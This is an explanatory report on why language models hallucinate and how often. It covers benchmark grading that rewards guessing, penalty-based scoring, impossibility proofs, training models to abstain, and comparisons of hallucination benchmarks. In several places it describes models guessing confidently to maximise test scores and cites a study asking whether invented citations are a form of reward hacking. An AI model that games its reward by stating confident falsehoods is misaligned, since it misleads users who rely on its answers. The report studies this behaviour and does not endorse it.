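Post-training removes many of the errors that pretraining leaves, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. According to the second half of the OpenAI theory, other errors remain because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random gains 1/365 of a point on average.

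Of the ten influential benchmarks the preprint examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, another model scores answers from 1 to 10, but the scoring instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some hallucination. These benchmarks matter even when developers don't train on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and which version of a model to release.

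Research on reinforcement learning suggests the same. *KARL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, cites earlier findings that standard training with automatic right-or-wrong checks makes models more confident and less likely to abstain, and worsens hallucination. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a different method, also describes right-or-wrong rewards as encouraging models to guess.

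It is less certain how much hallucination this explains. The argument establishes what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not how many of the false statements in actual products come from that pressure and how many from lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) points out that the OpenAI analysis names both causes but never separates them in an experiment. The criticism is fair, although the study is presented as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

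*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two camps, holding that some baseline of hallucination is unavoidable and that grading amplifies it. If so, better incentives would reduce hallucination considerably but not eliminate it.

### Scoring that rewards abstention

OpenAI proposes to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)·*t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive, and so better than the score for "I don't know", only when *c* is above *t*.

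| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | at 80% | at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2. Its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%, rather than the intended 75%.

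Several national exams use or have used penalties for wrong answers, and earlier hallucination tests tried them too. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty for an error, an approach called an open rubric, and in doing this in the main benchmarks that decide a model's reputation. Adding one more specialist hallucination test would change little if hundreds of others continued to reward guesses. Stating the penalty also avoids an argument about which penalty is right, because the same model can then be best at every penalty level by guessing when errors carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

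Even a model that responds perfectly to this scoring will make errors. If it is 91% confident and the threshold is 90%, it should answer, and it will be wrong nine times in a hundred. To allow no more than one error in a hundred such borderline answers, a developer has to set the threshold at 99% and the penalty at 99 points, and the model will then decline many questions it would have got right. Long answers are more likely to contain an error. A biography with 50 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, has about a 61% chance of containing no falsehood.

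Kalai and colleagues tested the incentives on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They applied a simple check to reduce hallucination. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise the model abstained. The published scores imply the following results under ordinary instructions:

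| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented two to four errors for each correct answer it lost. Most people would accept that trade-off in a medical or legal setting, but all four models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. This is the clearest evidence for the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from using methods that already work.

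When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. In a related comparison, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the older o4-mini when the questions stated the scoring, so its slightly lower accuracy under ordinary instructions evidently came from declining to guess.

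Just telling a model the penalty for an error also changed its behaviour. With a penalty of 1, stating it in the question raised GPT-5's average score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment did not train the models on the new scoring, so it doesn't show how much training would improve their scores.

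The authors also acknowledge a practical difficulty. Users rarely tell a chatbot how confident they want it to be. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's maximum load could kill someone, so a useful model has to infer the stakes.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination cannot be eliminated. The proofs are valid, but each paper defines hallucination differently, and none uses the usual definition.

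Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a method from the theory of computation called diagonalisation. They represent the truth as a function *f* that gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, there is some input for which its output differs from *f*. The proof then goes as follows:

1. List all the models in some class as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with every stage of training as a separate entry. Computer programs can always be listed in this way.
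2. List all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Define *f* so that the correct output for *s*₀ differs from what *h*₀ produces, the correct output for *s*₁ differs from what *h*₁ produces, and so on down the list.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input.

By the same argument, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs if the correct output for each input *s*ᵢ differs from the outputs of all the models up to *h*ᵢ. The argument doesn't depend on the model's design or training data.

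The proof shows that no single model can be right about every possible *f*, but it does so by constructing an *f* to contradict each model. Facts about birthdays or drug doses don't change according to what a model outputs. The definition also allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a similar proof, in which a model is instructed to write a grammatical sentence that it cannot write, and explicitly counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task.

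The preprint from OpenAI gives a counterexample. A program could combine a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense of the word, but under Xu and colleagues' definition it would hallucinate on almost every input. The two results are compatible, because a machine that cannot answer every question does not have to give false answers. The OpenAI definition is more useful to someone who wants to avoid being misled.

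In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply to Xu and colleagues that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone will ever ask one, even though there are infinitely many. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that when real models fail, the cause is the data or algorithms.

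That conclusion deals with the diagonal argument, but it may require far more training data than exists, and the theorem excludes cases where the training data differ from what people later ask about. The singleton result describes the problem that arises when the training data are large but finite.

Another group of proofs concerns breadth, meaning how much of what is true a model can state. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan consider a generator that receives more and more examples from an unknown "language", which here can stand for the set of all true statements. The only other information it has is a possibly infinite list of candidate languages that includes the correct one. It must produce new statements that belong to that language. They found a method that always succeeds eventually. Early on, it produces too many kinds of statement,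 and some are false. Later, it produces an ever narrower range of statements and leaves out much of what is true.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could eventually produce nothing false and still be able to produce every true statement it has not yet seen. They proved that, for most lists of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results.

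To see why, suppose that on an endless street either every house number exists or exactly one is missing. After any finite walk, a number that hasn't appeared may be the missing one or may be further along. A generator that includes all unseen numbers may name a house that doesn't exist, while one that leaves out a doubtful number may omit a real house. The problem goes away if someone says that there is no number 13. Kalavasis and colleagues prove more generally that, with examples of false statements as well as true ones, a generator can achieve both goals for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide the false examples.

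This trade-off is closer to real life than the diagonal argument, because a model that says less does make fewer mistakes. But an assistant can be useful without being able to state every truth, and it can decline to say whether number 13 exists. The proofs also count a generator as a failure if it could ever produce a false statement, however rarely. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) instead lets a generator keep making errors forever at a limited rate. The permitted rates form a strict hierarchy, in which a higher rate makes it possible to generate collections of languages that a lower rate does not. For practical purposes, a theory of how useful a generator can be at a given error rate would help more than another proof that the rate cannot be exactly zero.

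None of these proofs rules out a model that abstains whenever it would otherwise say something false. In practice, abstaining also discards some correct answers, between 3 and 13 per hundred questions for one crude method in the SimpleQA experiment. Fewer would be lost if models could identify their wrong answers more precisely.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) directly rebut the OpenAI theory in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that models cannot tell when to abstain. Like Marcus, they hold that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, learns only which words tend to occur together. Where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with whatever continues the pattern. In their account, a low probability means only that a phrase has little precedent, which gives the model no basis for deciding when to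 abstain. Better rewards can teach it to say "I don't know" more often, but not at the right times.

As evidence, Ackermann and Emanuilov offer a system called a Licensing Oracle, which checks each of the model's factual claims against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, whereas changing prompts and further training did not.

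The experiment supports using external checkers, and a bank or pharmacy with a complete database should probably use one. But the experiment cannot show that a checker is the only remedy, which the argument requires. A checker is also no better than its database, and nobody has a complete database for most of what people ask. The argument that a transformer must always produce some output is even weaker, because that output can be "I don't know".

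The evidence is against the central claim that models have no internal signal of their own ignorance. A simple example is the two-answer check, which compares two of a model's answers. If a model's uncertainty were unrelated to the truth, the check would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. For GPT-5, it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and only about a seventh of the correct ones.

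Semantic entropy, the measure behind the sotorasib example earlier, refines the same idea. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten different birthdays score ln 10, or about 2.3. A high score means the answer is probably made up. The method works from outside the model and needs no database, but it can't detect a firmly learned misconception, which also scores 0 because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

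In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They found a set of internal features that lead it to decline by default. When the model recognises a name, other features that respond to known entities suppress the refusal. The model declined to answer about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, but invented an answer when the researchers artificially switched on the known-entity features. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that these features affect what the model does.

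The same research shows how the signal can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised the name and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Its mechanism did not fully distinguish between knowing of a person and knowing a particular fact about them. This may help explain why models are prone to hallucinating obscure details about well-known subjects.

In its summary of the theory, OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can answer "I don't know", while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate its confidence on each question. Recognising a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it, but it is harder when the knowledge is partial, and larger models will always have partial knowledge of some subjects.

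### Training models to abstain

If models carry a partial signal of what they know, training might teach them to act on it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sets out a sensible way to judge the result. The researchers sort the test questions by whether the original model answers them correctly. A successful method keeps the correct answers and turns the wrong ones into abstentions. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, ideal training would leave 40 correct answers and 60 abstentions. If the model instead learned to decline half of all questions at random, it would give 20 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It would make half as many errors, but its remaining answers would be no more reliable than before.

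The most direct test of the incentive theory is *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Across several models and sets of questions, the size of that reward controlled the balance between accuracy and fewer errors. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, which held up best in larger models. Careful training on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could also help a model recognise more of the questions it should decline. OpenAI's account predicts these results and Ackermann and Emanuilov's does not, although "without severely harming" implies some loss of performance.

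Other methods try to avoid choosing the reward by hand. TIAR adapts to the difficulty of each question and needs no stated level of risk. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains models to follow a refusal with a clarification, which should make an abstention more useful to the user. A separate line of work, which includes *I-CALM* (2026), encourages abstention through instructions without changing the model's weights. *I-CALM* cites evidence that such instructions can change how often a model abstains, consistent with what happened when Kalai and colleagues told models the penalty for an error.

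Penalising errors in training does not by itself teach a model to judge well when to answer. Reinforcement learning often samples several answers to one question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the model abstains every time, all the scores are equal and none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model penalised heavily for errors early in training may therefore get stuck declining everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse, in which the model also loses the pull towards its original behaviour that normally keeps training from drifting, and proposes a fix.

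### What would settle the question

A controlled training experiment on a leading model would do the most to decide between the two sides. A developer could post-train two copies of one pretrained model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong scoring and the other with stated penalties for errors. Researchers would then test both on subjects not covered in post-training. If the second copy kept nearly all its correct answers and declined most of the other questions, incentives would be the main cause of the remaining hallucinations. If it could reduce errors only by giving up correct answers at the same rate, Ackermann and Emanuilov would be right that the signal is missing. The evidence so far suggests a result between these, and the number of correct answers lost would show how much a change in scoring can achieve.

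*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* has a design that would help show why models invent citations. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either, but an honest reply looks different in the two cases. Because ability is nearly constant, the comparison can show the effect of the incentive. The study also sets out to check whether the behaviour grows with post-training, changes with the prompt and is reflected in the model's internal state. If invented citations increased with post-training while the model's knowledge stayed the same, the increase would be hard to explain by lack of ability alone.

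No finite test can confirm that hallucination has been completely eliminated. If a model answers 3,000 questions without a falsehood, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model giving a million answers a day would give about a thousand false ones.

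## How often models hallucinate and whether the rate is falling

Language models' hallucination rates vary widely between tests. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinate in only about 1% of their claims. On HalluHard, which concentrates on obscure material and checks claims against the sources that the model cites, GPT-5-thinking hallucinates in 65% of cases. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. The HalluHard figure is more relevant to a lawyer looking for little-known cases, and the LongFact figure to a pupil writing about the French Revolution.

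Most tests cover one of three uses: recalling facts without tools, writing long answers with citations, or summarising a text the user supplies. Much less public evidence covers the mix of questions people ask in ordinary use.

### Recalling facts without tools

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests what a model knows when it cannot look anything up. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI agent generated the questions, according to an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

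The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that each model answers every question once, so the test does not measure consistency over repeated attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three scores for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
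- The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question neither adds nor subtracts anything.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which include partial answers and refusals.

This rate is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which can be much lower.

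Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It fails to give the right answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those failures that are wrong answers, is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Artificial Analysis rounds both scores, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. If Fable attempts every question that it doesn't fully decline, a user who believed all its answers would be misled by about 13% of them on questions as hard as these.

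Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a later version of Fable learned the answers to 100 questions that it now declines, and nothing else changed:

| Responses to 3,000 questions | Fable 5.2 now | After learning 100 more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,370 | 2,470 |
| Wrong | 360 | 360 |
| Declined or partial | 270 | 170 |
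| Accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| Net score | 67 | 70 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 68% |

The later version would answer more questions correctly and make no additional errors, yet its hallucination rate would rise by 11 points. Its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index would also fall. Accuracy makes up 10% of that index and the hallucination rate another 5%, so the new version would gain about 0.3 points for accuracy and lose about 0.5 for the higher rate. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to reward abstention, and this index now does, but the net score would be a better way to do it.

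Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4%, among the lowest on the leaderboard, but it gets far fewer questions right than Fable. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With its low hallucination rate, Argon would beat that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so its accuracy must be lower than that, at least 13 points below Fable's. However, Argon answers at most about 4% of all questions wrong, which is no more than a third of Fable's share.

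The better choice depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Argon gets only half the questions right, and a correct answer earns one point. Fable scores higher if an error loses one or two points, but Argon scores slightly higher if an error loses three, the penalty that corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold. If Argon gets more than half right, it takes the lead at a smaller penalty. A student revising for a quiz might prefer Fable, but a pharmacist without a reference book would probably be safer with Argon.

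GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to Fable, with a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's November report. Its net score is also below the top three, so it must be wrong on at least 13% of the questions.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model that knows little can score this low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, which is useful behaviour but leaves most questions unanswered.

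SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is still informative when models have no tools, but it has become too easy for models with web search. GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% accuracy with search, and Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. More than half of the model's errors might therefore be mistakes in the test.

### Long answers with citations

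HalluHard is closer to professional research. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). One legal question is whether a court should admit a witness's testimony that a mechanic had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. In one programming question, the model has to name five libraries in the language Scala that do a particular job. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, so that each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

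For the legal, research and medical conversations, Fan and colleagues split each response into individual claims and sampled five. An automatic judge searched the web for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and decided whether the source supported the claim. The hallucination rate in these three areas is the share of checkable claims that failed. For programming, the judge marked a whole response as hallucinated if it used a package, function or installation command that does not exist. The average in the last column below therefore combines shares of claims with shares of responses.

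| Model | Programming | Medical | Research | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 60.0% |
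| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% |

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. The rate fell most in research and medicine but rose slightly in programming. These models date from late 2025, and developers have released several stronger ones since, so the figures are a baseline, not an estimate of how the best systems perform now.

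A claim can fail on its reference, because the cited source does not exist or the model gets the source's details wrong, or on its content, because the source is real but does not support the claim. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the correct paper, which says that the answers should not change over time.

On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Checking that a cited paper exists therefore rules out only the less common problem. The researchers suggest that models reproduce titles more accurately than contents because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. The tested models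 also could not open PDFs from their search results, which made research papers particularly hard to use.

HalluHard's standard is strict enough that a true claim can count as a hallucination, so its rates are not shares of false statements. For example, a claim counts as a hallucination if the model gives the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that never mentions the dose. That error would matter to a doctor checking the guideline, but it would not mislead someone who only needs the dose.

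In the tasks that require citations, hallucination rates rise in later turns. The model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappear later. In programming, rates fall over the conversation. A user might start by asking for a whole application and move on to fixing one function, which gives the model less to make up. Long conversations are not always riskier, but a user who spots a false citation early may do better to start a new conversation.

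Fan and colleagues also tested when models abstain by asking 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some made up by the researchers and others real but obscure. The models declined more often when the item was fictitious and hallucinated more often when it was real. A made-up title does not appear in the training data, but an obscure real one may appear often enough to prompt a guess. This fits the Anthropic research described earlier, in which recognising a name could switch off a model's tendency to decline. A test made only of fictitious items, like the Hong Kong bookshop, may therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

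### Faithfulness to a supplied text

Vectara, an AI search company, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that measures how faithfully models summarise articles. A model can do well without having been trained on the subject, because the article contains all the information it needs. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that an automatic detector flags as unsupported, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as a summary with ten.

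Vectara has replaced its original articles with a larger and harder set, so rates from before and after the change are not comparable. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also for outsiders to check the results. It also reports each model's answer rate, because a model could otherwise improve its position by refusing to summarise difficult articles.

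The detector is the weakest part of the design. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that specialised detectors, including the one behind Vectara's original leaderboard, perform poorly on a difficult set of hand-labelled summaries. Its alternative, FaithJudge, gives a general language model a few human-labelled summaries of the same article before the model assesses a new one. The results match human labels much more closely, but people must first label summaries of every article.

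The detector's errors matter more as models get better. Suppose only 1% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the detector catches them all but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The leaderboard would show a rate of about 6%, most of it due to false alarms. A second model with twice as many real hallucinations would show about 7%. Small gaps between the leading models on any automatically graded test may therefore be weak evidence of which is more faithful.

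Google's FACTS benchmark combines four tests. Grounding covers faithfulness to a supplied document, and the others cover recall without search, answers with search, and questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores from its launch, where higher is better:

| Model | Search | Recall | Grounding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
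| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 76.4% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 55.8% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 30.6% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall average, at 68.8%. The remaining 31% is not its hallucination rate. The recall score, for instance, measures accuracy, so a model loses as much by declining a question as by inventing an answer.

In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got about twice as many questions right as Claude Opus 4.5, but the two were wrong about equally often because Claude declined to answer many more. Their recall scores on FACTS, 76.4% for Gemini and 30.6% for Claude, reflect a real difference in knowledge but are a poor guide to how often either model will mislead someone.

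The grounding scores are more surprising, because none of the three models reached 70% even though they had the document to consult. GPT-5 was level with Gemini on grounding despite being 20 points behind on recall, which suggests that knowing facts and keeping to a document are largely separate skills. A law firm choosing a model to summarise contracts should therefore not rely on a test of general knowledge.

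### Ordinary use

The public tests use difficult questions because easy ones would not separate good models from very good ones. The results therefore cannot show how often a typical user gets a false answer. Developers can best measure that because they have access to users' conversations.

Some of the lowest published rates come from developers. In 2025 OpenAI tested five of its models with browsing on, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore, a similar test based on biographies. The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. The prompts came from research benchmarks rather than customers, but requests to summarize a well-known subject are probably closer to everyday use than most of HalluHard's prompts.

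OpenAI also has an internal test made of ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reports that performance improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. An advantage of the test is that its prompts came from real people. But its hallucination rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the prompts were selected for past failures.

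Choosing prompts in this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model answers wrongly at random 10% of the time. If a developer collects 1,000 of its failures and asks it the same questions again, it will fail on only about 100 of them, an apparent improvement of 90% even though the model hasn't changed. Real errors are less random than this, so the effect would be smaller. Developers can avoid it by rerunning the old model on the same prompts as the new one and comparing those results, or by choosing prompts on which neither model has been tested.

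Developers also have a commercial interest in the results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The company had briefly altered the mathematics scores of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which made Astra look significantly better than both. It had also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was looking into reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. None of these were hallucination tests, and the cybersecurity change did not make Astra look better. Still, the episode shows that a company can easily change a comparison through its choice of settings. Outsiders could notice the changes only because somebody had saved the earlier versions.

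A few independent tests now use realistic professional work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, agents produce documents for 120 private tasks across 24 areas of law. Three automatic judges check each document against the source files, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest is. A supervising lawyer might treat a brief with an invented precedent the same way, so the test may be more useful to an employer than a hallucination rate per claim. But it does not show how many hallucinations a failed document contained.

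### Errors that a single rate combines

Some researchers doubt that the usual tests measure hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title and dealt with text. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought confident errors and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

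Kim and colleagues propose a test that asks the same question in several ways, without adding hints. There are three possible labels when the model's original answer is not correct:

- If some version of the question gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The model has the knowledge but does not use it reliably, as in the sotorasib example.
- If no version gets the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". DeepSeek-V3's three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday fit this description, although a few rewordings might have changed the label.
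- If no version gets the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, the result is "expressed uncertainty", which the researchers do not count as hallucination.

The labels help in choosing a remedy. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods on two models and found that methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which probably need outside information or more training. Methods for detecting hallucinations were better at flagging hedged answers than confident errors, a serious weakness because readers can already see the hedging. Assigning the labels also takes fairly little computation, since they stabilize after about ten rewordings.

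The labels are less suitable for counting how often users are misled. Under the rule as stated, a confident false answer to the original question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model answers "I don't know" to just one rewording, even though a user who asked only once got a false answer. If the model instead declines the original question but answers a rewording correctly, the rule labels this a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although a user who asked only the original question was not misled. A count of harm should start from the answer the user received, and rewordings can then help explain it.

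### Whether the rate is falling

The longest useful comparison comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones at the benchmark's launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, slightly above zero, and a hallucination rate of 48%, which together imply that it was wrong on nearly a third of all questions. The current leader, Fable 5.2, is wrong on about an eighth.

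Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so the real improvement in net score is probably larger than it looks. The effect on the hallucination rate is harder to predict. Removing a question that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy but does not change the hallucination rate, because that rate's denominator excludes correct answers.

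Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to a newer automatic grader in August, which raised scores slightly. Most models moved by less than a point on the overall index. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so the effect on this test alone could have been somewhat larger, but the new grader is very unlikely to account for a change from nearly a third to an eighth.

There is also little sign that developers have trained their models on the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorised the public answers would have scored higher on the public questions.

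A developer can reduce wrong answers by giving a model more knowledge or by making it decline more often. Anthropic's progress over the year came mainly from knowledge. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, about 57%, is no better than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%, so it is at least as likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is wrong less often because it can answer more of the questions correctly. Google's newest models have become much more cautious. When the test launched, the best model's hallucination rate was under 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is now about 4%.

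OpenAI's record is uneven. GPT-5's hallucination rate at launch was also more than three times the lowest, so around 80% or higher. The rate showed no sign of improvement by the following summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol was at 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) then measured GPT-6 Astra at 51%, with the same maximum effort and no loss of accuracy, which means it gave at least 44% fewer wrong answers than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59% in November, but Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in between, so the two figures do not establish that the rate rose.

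A sudden drop after a year without progress suggests that OpenAI changed how it trains its models, and that greater capability alone had not been enough to lower the rate. The drop fits the company's theory that models guess because ordinary grading rewards guessing, but Artificial Analysis' results can't confirm the theory because they don't show what OpenAI changed.

In HalluHard's test of long answers, GPT-5.2-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking on the same questions and with the same judge. Larger models also did better than smaller ones in the same family. The judge is reliable enough to detect a difference of this size, though perhaps not a much smaller one. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of verdicts about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. That check covered only about 120 claims from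 ten responses, all about academic research.

Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. More effort also tends to produce longer answers with more citations, which creates more opportunities for error. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of about 4% at medium effort, and Artificial Analysis reported 11% at high effort in October. Comparing one model at its best setting with another at its default could easily suggest a trend that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

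On balance, the best models make considerably fewer factual errors than a year ago, at least when answering short, difficult questions from memory. The evidence also suggests improvement on long answers, but it covers no models released after late 2025. Vectara has changed the articles it uses to test summaries, so its older results are a poor baseline for measuring progress. There is no independent series of measurements for ordinary use. The gap between developers has also become very wide, with rates of 4% and 59% for leading models released within a few months of each other.

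### A measurement that would settle it

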